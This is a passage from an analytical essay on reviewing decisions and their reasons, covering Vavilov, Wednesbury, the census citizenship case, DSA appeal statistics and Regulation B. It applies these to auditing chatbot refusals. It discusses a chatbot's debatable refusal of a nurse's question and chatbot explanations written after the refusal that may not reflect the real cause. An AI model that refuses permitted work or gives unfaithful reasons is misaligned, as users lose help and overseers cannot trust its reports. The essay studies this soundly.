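In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that her decision was unreasonable, because the exception could not reasonably cover the children of people who had no diplomatic privileges or immunities. They also restated how Canadian courts should review officials' decisions. A judge begins with the official's reasons, tries to follow them from the evidence to the conclusion, and then asks whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the facts and the law allow it. Anyone challenging the decision must show a serious flaw. Caselaw.Ninja's *Reasonableness Review* reproduces the judges' warning that such a review is not a "treasure hunt for error".

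A judge may fill gaps in an official's reasons from the record, such as the agency's past decisions or what the parties conceded. But if the reasoning has a fundamental flaw, she may not replace it with her own. The Supreme Court of Canada held that it "is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the official must justify the outcome in those reasons.

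Under this standard, a Canadian judge would set aside the bank's denial of the applicant with past defaults because the bank cited her postcode, even though it could easily have defended the denial by citing the defaults. The bank might then fairly deny her again for the defaults, but it would have to stop using postcodes, which would help later applicants.

The Federal Court of Appeal describes this as a substantial change in the law, since the Supreme Court of Canada had previously told judges to do their best to sustain officials' decisions. Two of the nine judges in *Vavilov* objected to the new approach. According to the Supreme Court's summary, they thought it gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own.

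In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work permit applicant objected that an immigration officer had used Chinook, a processing tool the applicant described as artificial intelligence. Canada's Federal Court found that the officer had made the decision, and it asked only whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not AI had been involved. That approach works when a person signs the reasons and can be held to them, but it gives less guidance when software both makes the decision and writes the explanation.

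Some decisions, like some chatbot refusals, come with no reasons. A Canadian judge reviewing such a decision looks for a rationale in the record. If she finds none, she has little choice but to focus on the outcome, and her review becomes much more like an ordinary check for errors.

### How much deference to give

English law long focused on outcomes. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), a town had let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admitted no children under 15. The owners challenged the condition and lost. Lord Greene said that a court could intervene if the authority had considered irrelevant matters or ignored relevant ones. Otherwise, it could intervene only if the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. His example was a teacher dismissed for having red hair. *Reason and Authority in Administrative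 Law* notes that Lord Greene treated this as a test of jurisdiction, or whether the authority had gone beyond its powers, which helps to explain why he made it so strict.

Decisions occasionally fail the test. In *In re Duffy* (2008), the House of Lords held that no reasonable person who knew the backgrounds of two men could have expected them to be impartial members of a commission on contentious parades in Northern Ireland. UK judges apply a stricter test when a decision interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights. Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality* explains that in these cases a court of first instance decides for itself whether the interference is proportionate, but gives special weight to the views of a decision-maker with relevant expertise.

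The choice of standard can decide a borderline case. Suppose a chatbot's policy lets it tell health workers how much of a medicine is dangerous, but requires it to refuse if the conversation shows a risk of self-harm. A user who says she is a nurse mentions an awful week and later asks about a common painkiller. The chatbot refuses, and the recorded reason is "User expresses distress, and a threshold could enable an overdose." The reviewer finds the nurse convincing and would have answered.

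Suppose the recorded reason had included one more sentence: "User says she is a nurse, but nothing else in the conversation supports this." The table lists the standards roughly from least to most deferential.

| Standard | What the reviewer asks | Original reason | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | Would I have refused? | Fails | Fails |
| Canadian reasonableness | Is the reasoning coherent, and do the facts and policy allow it? | Fails | Passes |
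| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept this evidence as enough for the factual finding? | Passes, narrowly | Passes |
| Arbitrariness | Does the explanation cover the relevant factors and connect the facts to the choice? | Fails | Passes |
| *Wednesbury* unreasonableness | Could any reasonable decision-maker have refused? | Passes | Passes |

De novo review means deciding afresh, so the extra sentence doesn't affect it. The original reason fails two of the other tests because it ignores the user's occupation, which the policy makes important. It passes the substantial-evidence test, which covers only the factual finding that she might be at risk, because her remark is some evidence of that. Lawyers disagree about the order of the middle rows, and US courts often treat substantial-evidence and arbitrariness review as nearly the same when the dispute is about facts. The original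 refusal passes the last test, but an English judge could still quash it on Lord Greene's separate ground of ignoring a relevant matter.

An auditor's overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that she reverses, therefore depends heavily on her standard. Two auditors could read the same 500 refusals, agree on every fact and still report very different rates, so an overturn rate means little unless the standard is stated.

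It is less clear that a chatbot deserves any deference. The Supreme Court of Canada bases deference on the legislature's decision to entrust a matter to an official, and no legislature has entrusted anything to a chatbot. The company that runs it may have a better claim to deference, since it chose the policy and bears the consequences. An auditor could accept the company's policy for the audit, then decide for herself what each rule means and whether the chatbot applied it correctly. She would defer only where the policy allows more than one answer, because reversing refusals in those cases would mostly reflect her own preferences.

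### A sound reason that was not the real one

Courts applying any of these standards normally take the stated reason at face value, but the US Supreme Court did not in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, had decided to ask people in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Government experts predicted that the question would discourage many immigrants from responding and lead to an undercount of about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

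Ross's decision passed the ordinary test. The Census Bureau wanted to rely on existing government records, but it would then have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if the census asked about citizenship. Ross considered the Bureau's advice and explained why he rejected it, and the Supreme Court found that the evidence supported his choice.

But a lower court had already made the government complete its records, which added more than 12,000 pages. According to the summary in Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), they showed that Ross had taken steps to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for voting rights. His staff had tried to get other agencies to ask for the data before they turned to the Justice Department, whose request supposedly led to the decision. The Supreme Court sent the matter back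 by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", as quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

The Court rejected Ross's reason because it was unfaithful, even though it was sound. The Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) cites Justice Thomas's observation in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. Justice Alito wrote that the judiciary had "no authority to stick its nose" into whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones. Their objection has some force, because officials usually have several motives and a judge who dislikes a policy can always look for a hidden one. But the mismatch here was unusually plain, and judges rarely see evidence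 of this kind because they normally require a strong preliminary showing of bad faith before looking beyond the official record.

An auditor of a chatbot can change a detail in a request and run it again, though she has no emails to find. Nobody could rerun Ross's decision without the Justice Department's letter.

### Testing the premises

*Respect for the person.* Canadian judges hold that officials must justify a decision to the person it affects, and that harsher consequences call for fuller reasons. An official cannot send someone a letter without real reasons and then defend the decision with internal files that the person never saw. This requirement seems right for a cancelled citizenship or a report to the police, but much less compelling for a chatbot that declines to write a limerick. The Supreme Court of Canada does not require reasons for every decision, and its rules concern public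 power. A user can also usually take a refused request to another chatbot, unlike a loan applicant whom every lender has rejected.

The judges also cite the view that people who receive reasons are more likely to feel fairly treated. An auditor should give this argument little weight, because a persuasive false explanation might produce the same feeling.

*Correction of the rule.* The cases support this premise better. The road safety agency's mistake affected every new car in the country, and the Canadian official's reading of the exception could have applied to any child of an undercover agent, including Vavilov's older brother. A rate audit would have helped little with either mistake, because the agency had made a single decision and there were too few such children to compare.

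However, the premise holds only if the stated reason drives the decisions. An official who learns that she has misread a statute can apply the right reading next time. If a chatbot's stated reasons have little to do with what produces its refusals, correcting them may change only the explanations. Chance and Chang saw something like this when definitions they added to a prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

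*Guidance for later cases.* An official who gives a reason commits to treating similar cases alike. In Canada, an official who departs from an agency's established practice has to explain why, and the US road safety agency owed a fuller explanation because it was reversing its own rule. But reasons don't guarantee consistency, since US immigration judges also give them and grant rates still differ enormously within a single court. A chatbot does not normally consult its earlier refusals, so its reasons can guide later decisions only if the operator reads them and then changes the policy or the training.

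### Better drafting and the same result

Justice Black dissented in *Chenery* partly because he thought the ruling would accomplish little. He wrote that the Supreme Court could make the SEC use more words, but he found it hard to imagine how they would make its purpose clearer. He also feared that demands for detailed findings would slow agencies down and give judges a way to impose their own policies. Canadian practice may be moving toward such demands. Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness* concludes from *Mason v. Canada*, a later Supreme Court of Canada case, that officials should expressly address every relevant argument a party makes.

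This objection is more serious for language models than for officials. In the nurse's case, one extra sentence turned a failure into a pass under two standards, and a model can easily write such a sentence for either decision. The Canadian judges usually reply that writing reasons makes officials examine their own thinking, but nobody can assume that of a model, especially when it writes the reason after refusing.

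A better reply is that specific reasons are easier to test. If the chatbot refused because nothing supported the user's claim to be a nurse, it should answer the same question when the conversation does support that claim. "This could be harmful" doesn't give reviewers such a definite prediction to test. Reviewers who reward specific reasons over merely thorough ones will at least get reasons they can check.

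Black was right about the SEC. After the case went back, the SEC again refused to let the managers convert their shares, this time citing its own experience. The Court upheld the refusal in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947), so the managers gained nothing from their earlier landmark win. Other cases ended differently. The U.S. Department of Justice records that, after *State Farm*, the government required automatic restraints in all new cars, with a four-year phase-in from September 1986. The census ruling left the government free to try again with a better reason, as SCOTUSblog reported, but officials were running out of time to print the forms, and the 2020 census went ahead without the question. In *Vavilov*, the judges did not send the case back.

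Finding out how often a second decision matches the first would take data on ordinary cases, not just four famous ones. A repeated result is not always a failure, since the first decision may have been right for the wrong reason. Trying again is also much faster with a chatbot. The managers waited four years for the second *Chenery* ruling, while an operator can correct a policy and rerun a refused request in seconds. If the chatbot refuses again with a new justification, and does so once more after the operator rules that one out, the auditor has good reason to suspect that none of the stated reasons is the real one.

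Courts also see very few cases, for much the same reasons Mashaw gave about welfare appeals. An auditor can instead apply the *State Farm* list to a random sample of refusals, but she also needs to check a sample of the requests the chatbot answered.

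## Whether appeals show how often content moderators are wrong

Courts review very few official decisions, but social media users appeal millions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that people in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. This reversal rate doesn't show how often platforms are wrong, because the same 30% could arise if they were wrong 2% or 46% of the time.

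### Three steps for challenging a decision

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives EU users these rights. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, Article 17 requires the platform to send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out, the platform must state the restriction, the facts it relied on and whether it used automation. It must also give the legal or contractual ground, explain why the content falls under it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

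Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform has to handle complaints promptly and without discrimination, and it can't leave the outcome entirely to software.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven of these bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays regardless of who wins. The bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) explains that platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. Users can still go to court.

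### One set of decisions, several overturn rates

Appeals Centre Europe is an Article 21 body in Dublin that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers more than 10,200 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
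| Default decision in the user's favour | 7,378 |

When a platform fails to send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre finds for the user by default, without having seen the content. Leaving these cases out gives an overturn rate of 1,714 of 2,907, or 59%. Counting them as overturned gives 9,092 of 10,285, or 88%. If the platforms were right in every default case, the Centre would have found fault with only 1,714 of the 10,285 decisions, or 17%.

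The Centre uses 59% as its headline figure, which seems right because a default shows only that the platform sent nothing. But the figure covers only cases for which platforms sent the content. Meta sent it for fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content. A platform could also improve its figures by sending only the cases it expected to win, and outsiders could not detect this.

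The treatment of defaults also makes the Centre's figures hard to compare over time. Appeals Centre Europe's first report, *Transparency Report* (2025), included defaults in its overturn rate of more than 75%. The next report excluded them and gave a rate of 59%, so the large apparent improvement may never have happened.

The Centre asks whether a platform's decision followed its own policies, including any exceptions it makes with reference to human rights. In December 2025, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require, so the Centre overturned the removal and recommended limiting the photo to adults. Meta restored it in March. The Centre's test judges the outcome, so a removal can pass even if the user received a useless explanation.

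The results differ considerably by type of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Share of eligible disputes | Decisions after content review | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | 44% | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | 16% | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up reported content | 39% | More than 2,100 | 63% |

About three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up, so the 59% mostly doesn't reflect wrongful removals. Suspensions were the most common type of dispute but made up very few of the reviewed cases, because platforms so rarely sent the content. If the Centre had reviewed each type in proportion to the eligible disputes and overturned the same share of each as it did, its overall overturn rate would have been about 49%. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that the few suspensions it reviewed were typical.

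The overturn rate also depends on a handful of organisations. Three groups that campaign against hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, over a third of the total. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, and in 84% of those brought by the Slovak group, digiQ. These groups search for posts that they believe break the rules, so a high overturn rate partly reflects how well they choose. It is little evidence of how many of the posts that platforms leave up are hateful.

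By the third report, for October 2025 to September 2026, the overturn rate after content review had risen to 74%. The rise may have come from disputes about fraud, which the Centre had started to take. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* gives a rate of 86% for more than 1,000 suspected scams that platforms had left up. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) gives a total of nearly 5,000 reviewed decisions. On those round numbers, the rate without the scams would still be about 71%, so they account for only about 3 points of the 15-point rise. The rest could come from worse moderation, other changes in the caseload, or the new reviewers the Centre hired when it more than doubled its team.

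Other bodies report different rates. User Rights, in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, present these figures as evidence that platforms need outside correction. Platforms may well need it, but the figures come from cases brought by people who were unhappy enough to complain.

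### Who appeals

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. Of the 5,000 users whose posts should have stayed up, 20% appeal. Of the 95,000 whose posts broke the rules, 1% appeal. A reviewer then decides every appeal correctly. The next year, the only change is that 5% of the users whose posts broke the rules appeal.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
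| Appeals against correct removals | 950 | 4,750 |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 17% |
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |

The platform is no more accurate in the second year, but its overturn rate has fallen by two-thirds. Conversely, if wrongful removals doubled to 10,000 and the share of rightly removed users who appealed rose from 1% to 2.1%, the overturn rate would stay at 51%.

With a perfect reviewer, the relationship is simple when written in odds:

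odds that an appeal succeeds = odds that a removal is wrong × (appeal rate of the wrongly removed / appeal rate of the rightly removed)

In the first year, that is 5/95 × 20/1 = 1.05, which corresponds to an overturn rate of 51%. To calculate an error rate from an overturn rate, an auditor needs the ratio in brackets, which cannot be calculated from appeals data. The Commission's 30% overturn rate corresponds to odds of 0.43. If users with a good case are 20 times as likely to appeal as others, the error rate is about 2%. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, it is 30%. If users with a good case are only half as likely to appeal, perhaps because spammers contest everything automatically, it is 46%.

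The overturn rate can change when appealing becomes cheaper or easier. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which an outside dispute body made platforms' decisions more accurate. Complainants paid a fee and got it back only if they won, which discouraged people with weak cases. In the EU, users can choose among the Article 21 bodies, and competition has driven the fees to zero. The Hungarian body dropped its fee of about 10 euros in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues complain that free filing encourages quantity over quality. They write from their experience with a working group of platforms, which pay for the disputes, so they have some reason to dislike free filing. But they are probably right that it attracts more weak cases, so a body that dropped its fee should expect a lower overturn rate even if platforms moderated as before.

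Meta's figures may soon change for a similar reason. On 30 November 2026 the Commission gave the company four months to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting form, and Meta has promised to cut that to two. People who would have given up halfway will now finish, and nobody knows whether their cases are stronger or weaker than those of people who persisted.

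### What the number of reversals proves

Although the overturn rate fell from 51% to 17% in the example, the number of successful appeals was 1,000 in both years. So at least 1,000 of the 100,000 removals were wrong, whoever else appealed. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, argue in their purely theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals are a poor estimate of how many removals are wrong but a good lower bound, because wrong removals that nobody appeals can only add to the total.

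In their illustration, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7% and so broken its promise, and nobody needed to draw a sample to find out. Some reversals may be favours or mistakes, but the conclusion holds unless these account for at least 17,000 of the 47,000, or about 36%.

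The bound holds only if each reversal concerns a removal in the batch and the second reviewer uses the same evidence and standard. A reviewer who restores posts whenever she is in doubt will inflate it. The bound also works better for complaints to the platform than for out-of-court disputes, because a platform that reverses itself has admitted an error, whereas an outside body may only disagree with the platform. Platforms often reject outside bodies' decisions. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Meta had implemented about half of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in the cases where Meta replied. At User Rights, close to 90% of TikTok cases ended in line with the body's view, compared with about 13% of Meta cases.

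For the EU as a whole, the bound is very low. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. At that pace, the eight would file about 2.5 billion in two years. Even if they had made all of the roughly 50 million reversals that the Commission reports, the bound would be only 2%, and the true error rate could be almost anything above that.

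### Sampling the decisions nobody appealed

An auditor can estimate how many errors appeals miss by reviewing a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. In the first year of the example, 4,000 of the 98,050 unappealed removals are wrong. If she reviews 2,000 at random, she should find about 82 errors, or 4.1%. Applying that rate to all the unappealed removals gives about 4,000 errors. Adding the 1,000 that appeals uncovered brings the total to about 5,000, or 5% of all removals, with a margin of error of a little under one percentage point.

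In the second year, she would find about 85 errors in her 2,000 and again arrive at 5%. She would also learn that only a fifth of the users with a good case had appealed. If she broke the sample down by language or by policy, she could see where wronged users tend not to appeal, and the platform could look for errors there without waiting for complaints.

Sampling requires more accuracy from the reviewer than appeals do. Suppose she is slightly too lenient and calls 5% of correct removals wrong. Among the first year's appeals, this would raise the overturn rate only from 51% to 54%. In the sample, where nearly all the removals are correct, it would raise the apparent error rate from 4.1% to 8.9%. A second reviewer should therefore check every removal she calls wrong and some of those she approves.

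Posts that platforms leave up need a separate, much larger sample. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two violations. An auditor could instead sample more heavily from posts that users had reported or that the platform's software had scored as risky, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Sampling only reported posts would bring back the selection problem, since people can report only what they see.

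Only the platform can easily draw any of these samples, because it holds the content. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of their accuracy, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define "accuracy". A platform could calculate the indicator from complaint outcomes, and the figure would then depend on who had complained.

### Reasons that nobody can check

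Outsiders have limited information for judging the reasons behind moderation decisions. Article 24(5) of the Act requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public Transparency Database run by the Commission. The database omits the moderated content for privacy, so a researcher sees a category, some details of the decision and perhaps a few sentences of text.

Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), estimated that more than 99.8% of the statements cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. That is unsurprising, since platforms mostly enforce their own rules, but many statements give no further detail. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews earlier research and notes that the free-text explanations are often formulaic, and that nearly half the platforms in one study supplied nothing meaningful beyond the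 compulsory category. Breaking a platform's terms is a sound reason for acting against a post, but nobody can check whether the post broke them unless the platform says which term it applied.

Platforms are only partly to blame for this, because the official categories overlap. Ranucci and colleagues examined the 17 categories a platform must choose from, one of which is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its subcategories include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with more specific categories such as the protection of minors. Any post that breaks a specific rule also breaks the terms, so the platform often has two true labels to choose from and no instruction about which to use. The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to match 447 policy documents to the categories, and 21.4% of the labels it assigned were this catch-all. That result is weak, because a human reader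 agreed with only 12% of the catch-all labels in a small check.

Vague labels make counts unreliable, as well as reasons. If one platform files nude photos under the catch-all and another files them under a specific heading, comparing their totals for either category shows only that they file differently. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit of 353 million statements, covered the same eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues later studied. Trujillo and colleagues recall one discrepancy from that research. X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their periodic transparency reports, but their database entries recorded the corresponding actions as not fully automated, so an auditor could not rely on the records even to find out whether a person had been involved.

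The European Commission has since standardised the periodic reports and matched their categories to the database's. It said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that researchers could now check the two against each other at scale. When Trujillo and colleagues compared the two, they found problems at all eight platforms, some of which had submitted conflicting information to the two systems. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Discrepancies like these are evidence of poor record-keeping. A platform with poor records might still moderate well, but an auditor would need other evidence to show that it did.

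### A few rulings with full reasons

Meta's Oversight Board received about 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and published about a dozen decisions, each with pages of reasoning. Because the Board picks difficult and important cases, the share of Meta's decisions it overturns doesn't show how accurate Meta's moderation is overall. Its rulings are more useful for finding out why a moderation decision was wrong.

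*Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2021) concerned a Brazilian Instagram post that used photographs of breasts to show the symptoms of cancer. Instagram's software removed the post, although Meta's rules expressly allowed it. Meta restored it after the Board took the case, then argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still heard the case and found that the software had failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. It recommended better detection of text in images, and Meta made changes. The Board later reported that, over 30 days in early 2023, these changes had helped send human reviewers an additional 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

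*Öcalan's Isolation* (2021) concerned a post about the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Moderators removed the post as support for a dangerous person. While the case was pending, Meta discovered that it had written guidance in 2017 allowing users to discuss the conditions of his imprisonment, but had lost that guidance in 2018 when it moved to a new review system. Moderators had worked without the guidance for three years. Appeals to Meta would have been a poor way to find this mistake, since the staff who heard them presumably lacked the guidance too. A random sample of decisions graded by Meta's own reviewers would have missed the mistake for the same reason.

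Since its first rulings, the Board has also pressed Meta to tell users which specific rule they broke. Meta gradually introduced such messages for hate speech and some other policies, but the Board can't tell how many similar faults there are in the cases it never hears.

Sometimes the overturn rate alone should have been enough to reveal a mistake. In *Colombian Police Cartoon* (2022), Meta had added a cartoon of police violence to a bank of forbidden images, and its software automatically removed copies of anything in the bank. Of the users affected, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. Selection hardly matters here because everyone had posted the same picture, so a mistake about one copy was very likely a mistake about the rest. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank and kept triggering removals until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that Meta reassess any banked image when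 users often appeal its removal and usually win.

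## Whether credit denials state their real reasons

When Instagram removes a post, the user can at least reread it and look up the rule. A rejected loan applicant normally can't see the scoring model or other applicants' files, so she depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her.

US law long provided for both kinds of audit through Regulation B, the federal rules that carry out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The effects test let regulators and plaintiffs compare a lender's outcomes across groups. The rules on adverse action notices require a lender that rejects an application to give the applicant its specific principal reasons. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the effects test and kept the notices. The notices now matter more, but a lender that follows the rules exactly still has some choice about which reasons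 count as principal.

### What the effects test could catch

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised that a lender could discriminate without meaning to. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, describes the old test in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A neutral practice could be illegal if it had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. The lender could defend it by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence failed if another practice would meet that need equally well with less disparity.

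Suppose a car lender rejects anyone with less than three years of credit history. It turns down 120 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Latino applicants. People with short histories do default more often, so the lender has a business need for the rule. But suppose records of rent payments predict defaults equally well, and a rule based on them would reject 120 white and 150 Latino applicants. The lender would probably have lost under the effects test. Yet all 300 letters to Latino applicants would have accurately cited length of credit history, so an auditor could have read every one without finding the problem.

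The test was harder to use than this example suggests. Lenders must record race for most home loans, but Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about it for car loans and credit cards. Anyone comparing outcomes for those products usually had to estimate applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, and errors in the estimates could hide a real gap or distort its size.

### The rule of April 2026

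The CFPB published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April, and it took effect on 21 July. Regulation B, which had referred to the effects test since 1977, now states that the Act does not provide for such a test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it anyway.

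The Bureau argues mainly from the Act's wording. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* quotes its conclusion that the Act neither mentions effects claims nor uses the kind of language about effects that supports them under other statutes. The 1977 rule had relied instead on congressional committee reports. NCLC replies that Congress modelled the Act on the approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the Supreme Court applied an effects test to employment, and that Congress amended the Act several times without rejecting the regulators' reading.

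After *Loper Bright*, judges will have to decide this for themselves, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether they will agree with the Bureau. The change was less abrupt in practice than it looks, because the Bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used the effects test in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

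Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three co-plaintiffs filed one of them, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Two of the co-plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lending models for disparities, so they could also lose business because of the rule. The plaintiffs argue that the Bureau misread the Act. They also argue that it acted arbitrarily by weighing costs and benefits badly and failing to answer many of the comments. A court could accept the second argument and cancel the rule without deciding what the Act means.

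The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Boston's federal district court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which helps to represent them. The first case was still under way and its plaintiffs had not asked for a temporary block, so the rule was already in force.

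### Where outcome tests survive

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other home loans. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in a 5-4 decision in 2015. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) describes a January proposal by the federal housing department to drop its regulation on them. That would remove the department's guidance but could not undo the Court's reading of the statute.

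The largest gap is in credit unrelated to housing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business credit among the products most affected. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

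For these products, applicants have to rely mainly on state law. NCLC considers the statutes in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York particularly strong. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

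Counting also still has some use under federal law. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* still forbids lenders to use a neutral factor as an intentional proxy for race or sex, or to treat similar applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, even without a conscious intent to discriminate. One of its examples is a lender that relaxes its standards for a white applicant but not for a similar minority applicant. An auditor can look for this by comparing matched files, which is close to a consistency test. If the lender's stated reason for the difference is a pretext, the lender has broken the law.

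Under Regulation B, she can no longer win with the car lender's figures of 120 and 300 alone. *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (National Mortgage Professional, 2026) describes the result as a shift of legal risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document their decisions.

### What lenders must still tell the people they reject

The April rule did not change the section on adverse action notices. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it rejects her, it must give its specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them.

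The commentary comes close to requiring faithful reasons. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any principal reason. In the earlier example, a bank marked an applicant down for her postcode, but its letter cited her short credit history. That letter would be unlawful even though her history really was short. The lender must disclose a principal reason such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

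The reasons must also come from the stage that produced the denial. If a scoring model rejects the application, the lender must cite factors from the model. If the application passes the model and a loan officer then rejects it, the lender must cite what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a band between pass and fail and an officer then rejects the application, the lender must cite reasons from both stages. An auditor therefore needs a log of which stage stopped each application, because the denial letter will rarely show this.

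But a lender must disclose only the factors behind a denial, not how or why they hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though it advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The Bureau used to give lenders more guidance on algorithms. In circular 2022-03, which Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* summarises, it told lenders that they owed applicants specific reasons even if a model was too complex for the lender to identify them. In a second circular, CFPB (2023), it told lenders using AI not to rely on its checklist of sample reasons for denial letters when those reasons did not accurately describe why they had rejected someone.

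According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, almost a year before it removed the effects test. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the regulation and its commentary require them. The more serious loss may be a footnote in the 2022 circular. In it, the Bureau warned that explanations computed after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for some models.

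### Two lawful letters for one applicant

Even a simple scoring model's decision can have more than one accurate explanation. Suppose a lender gives points for payment history, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and length of credit history. Applicants need 90 points to pass, and one applicant has 75.

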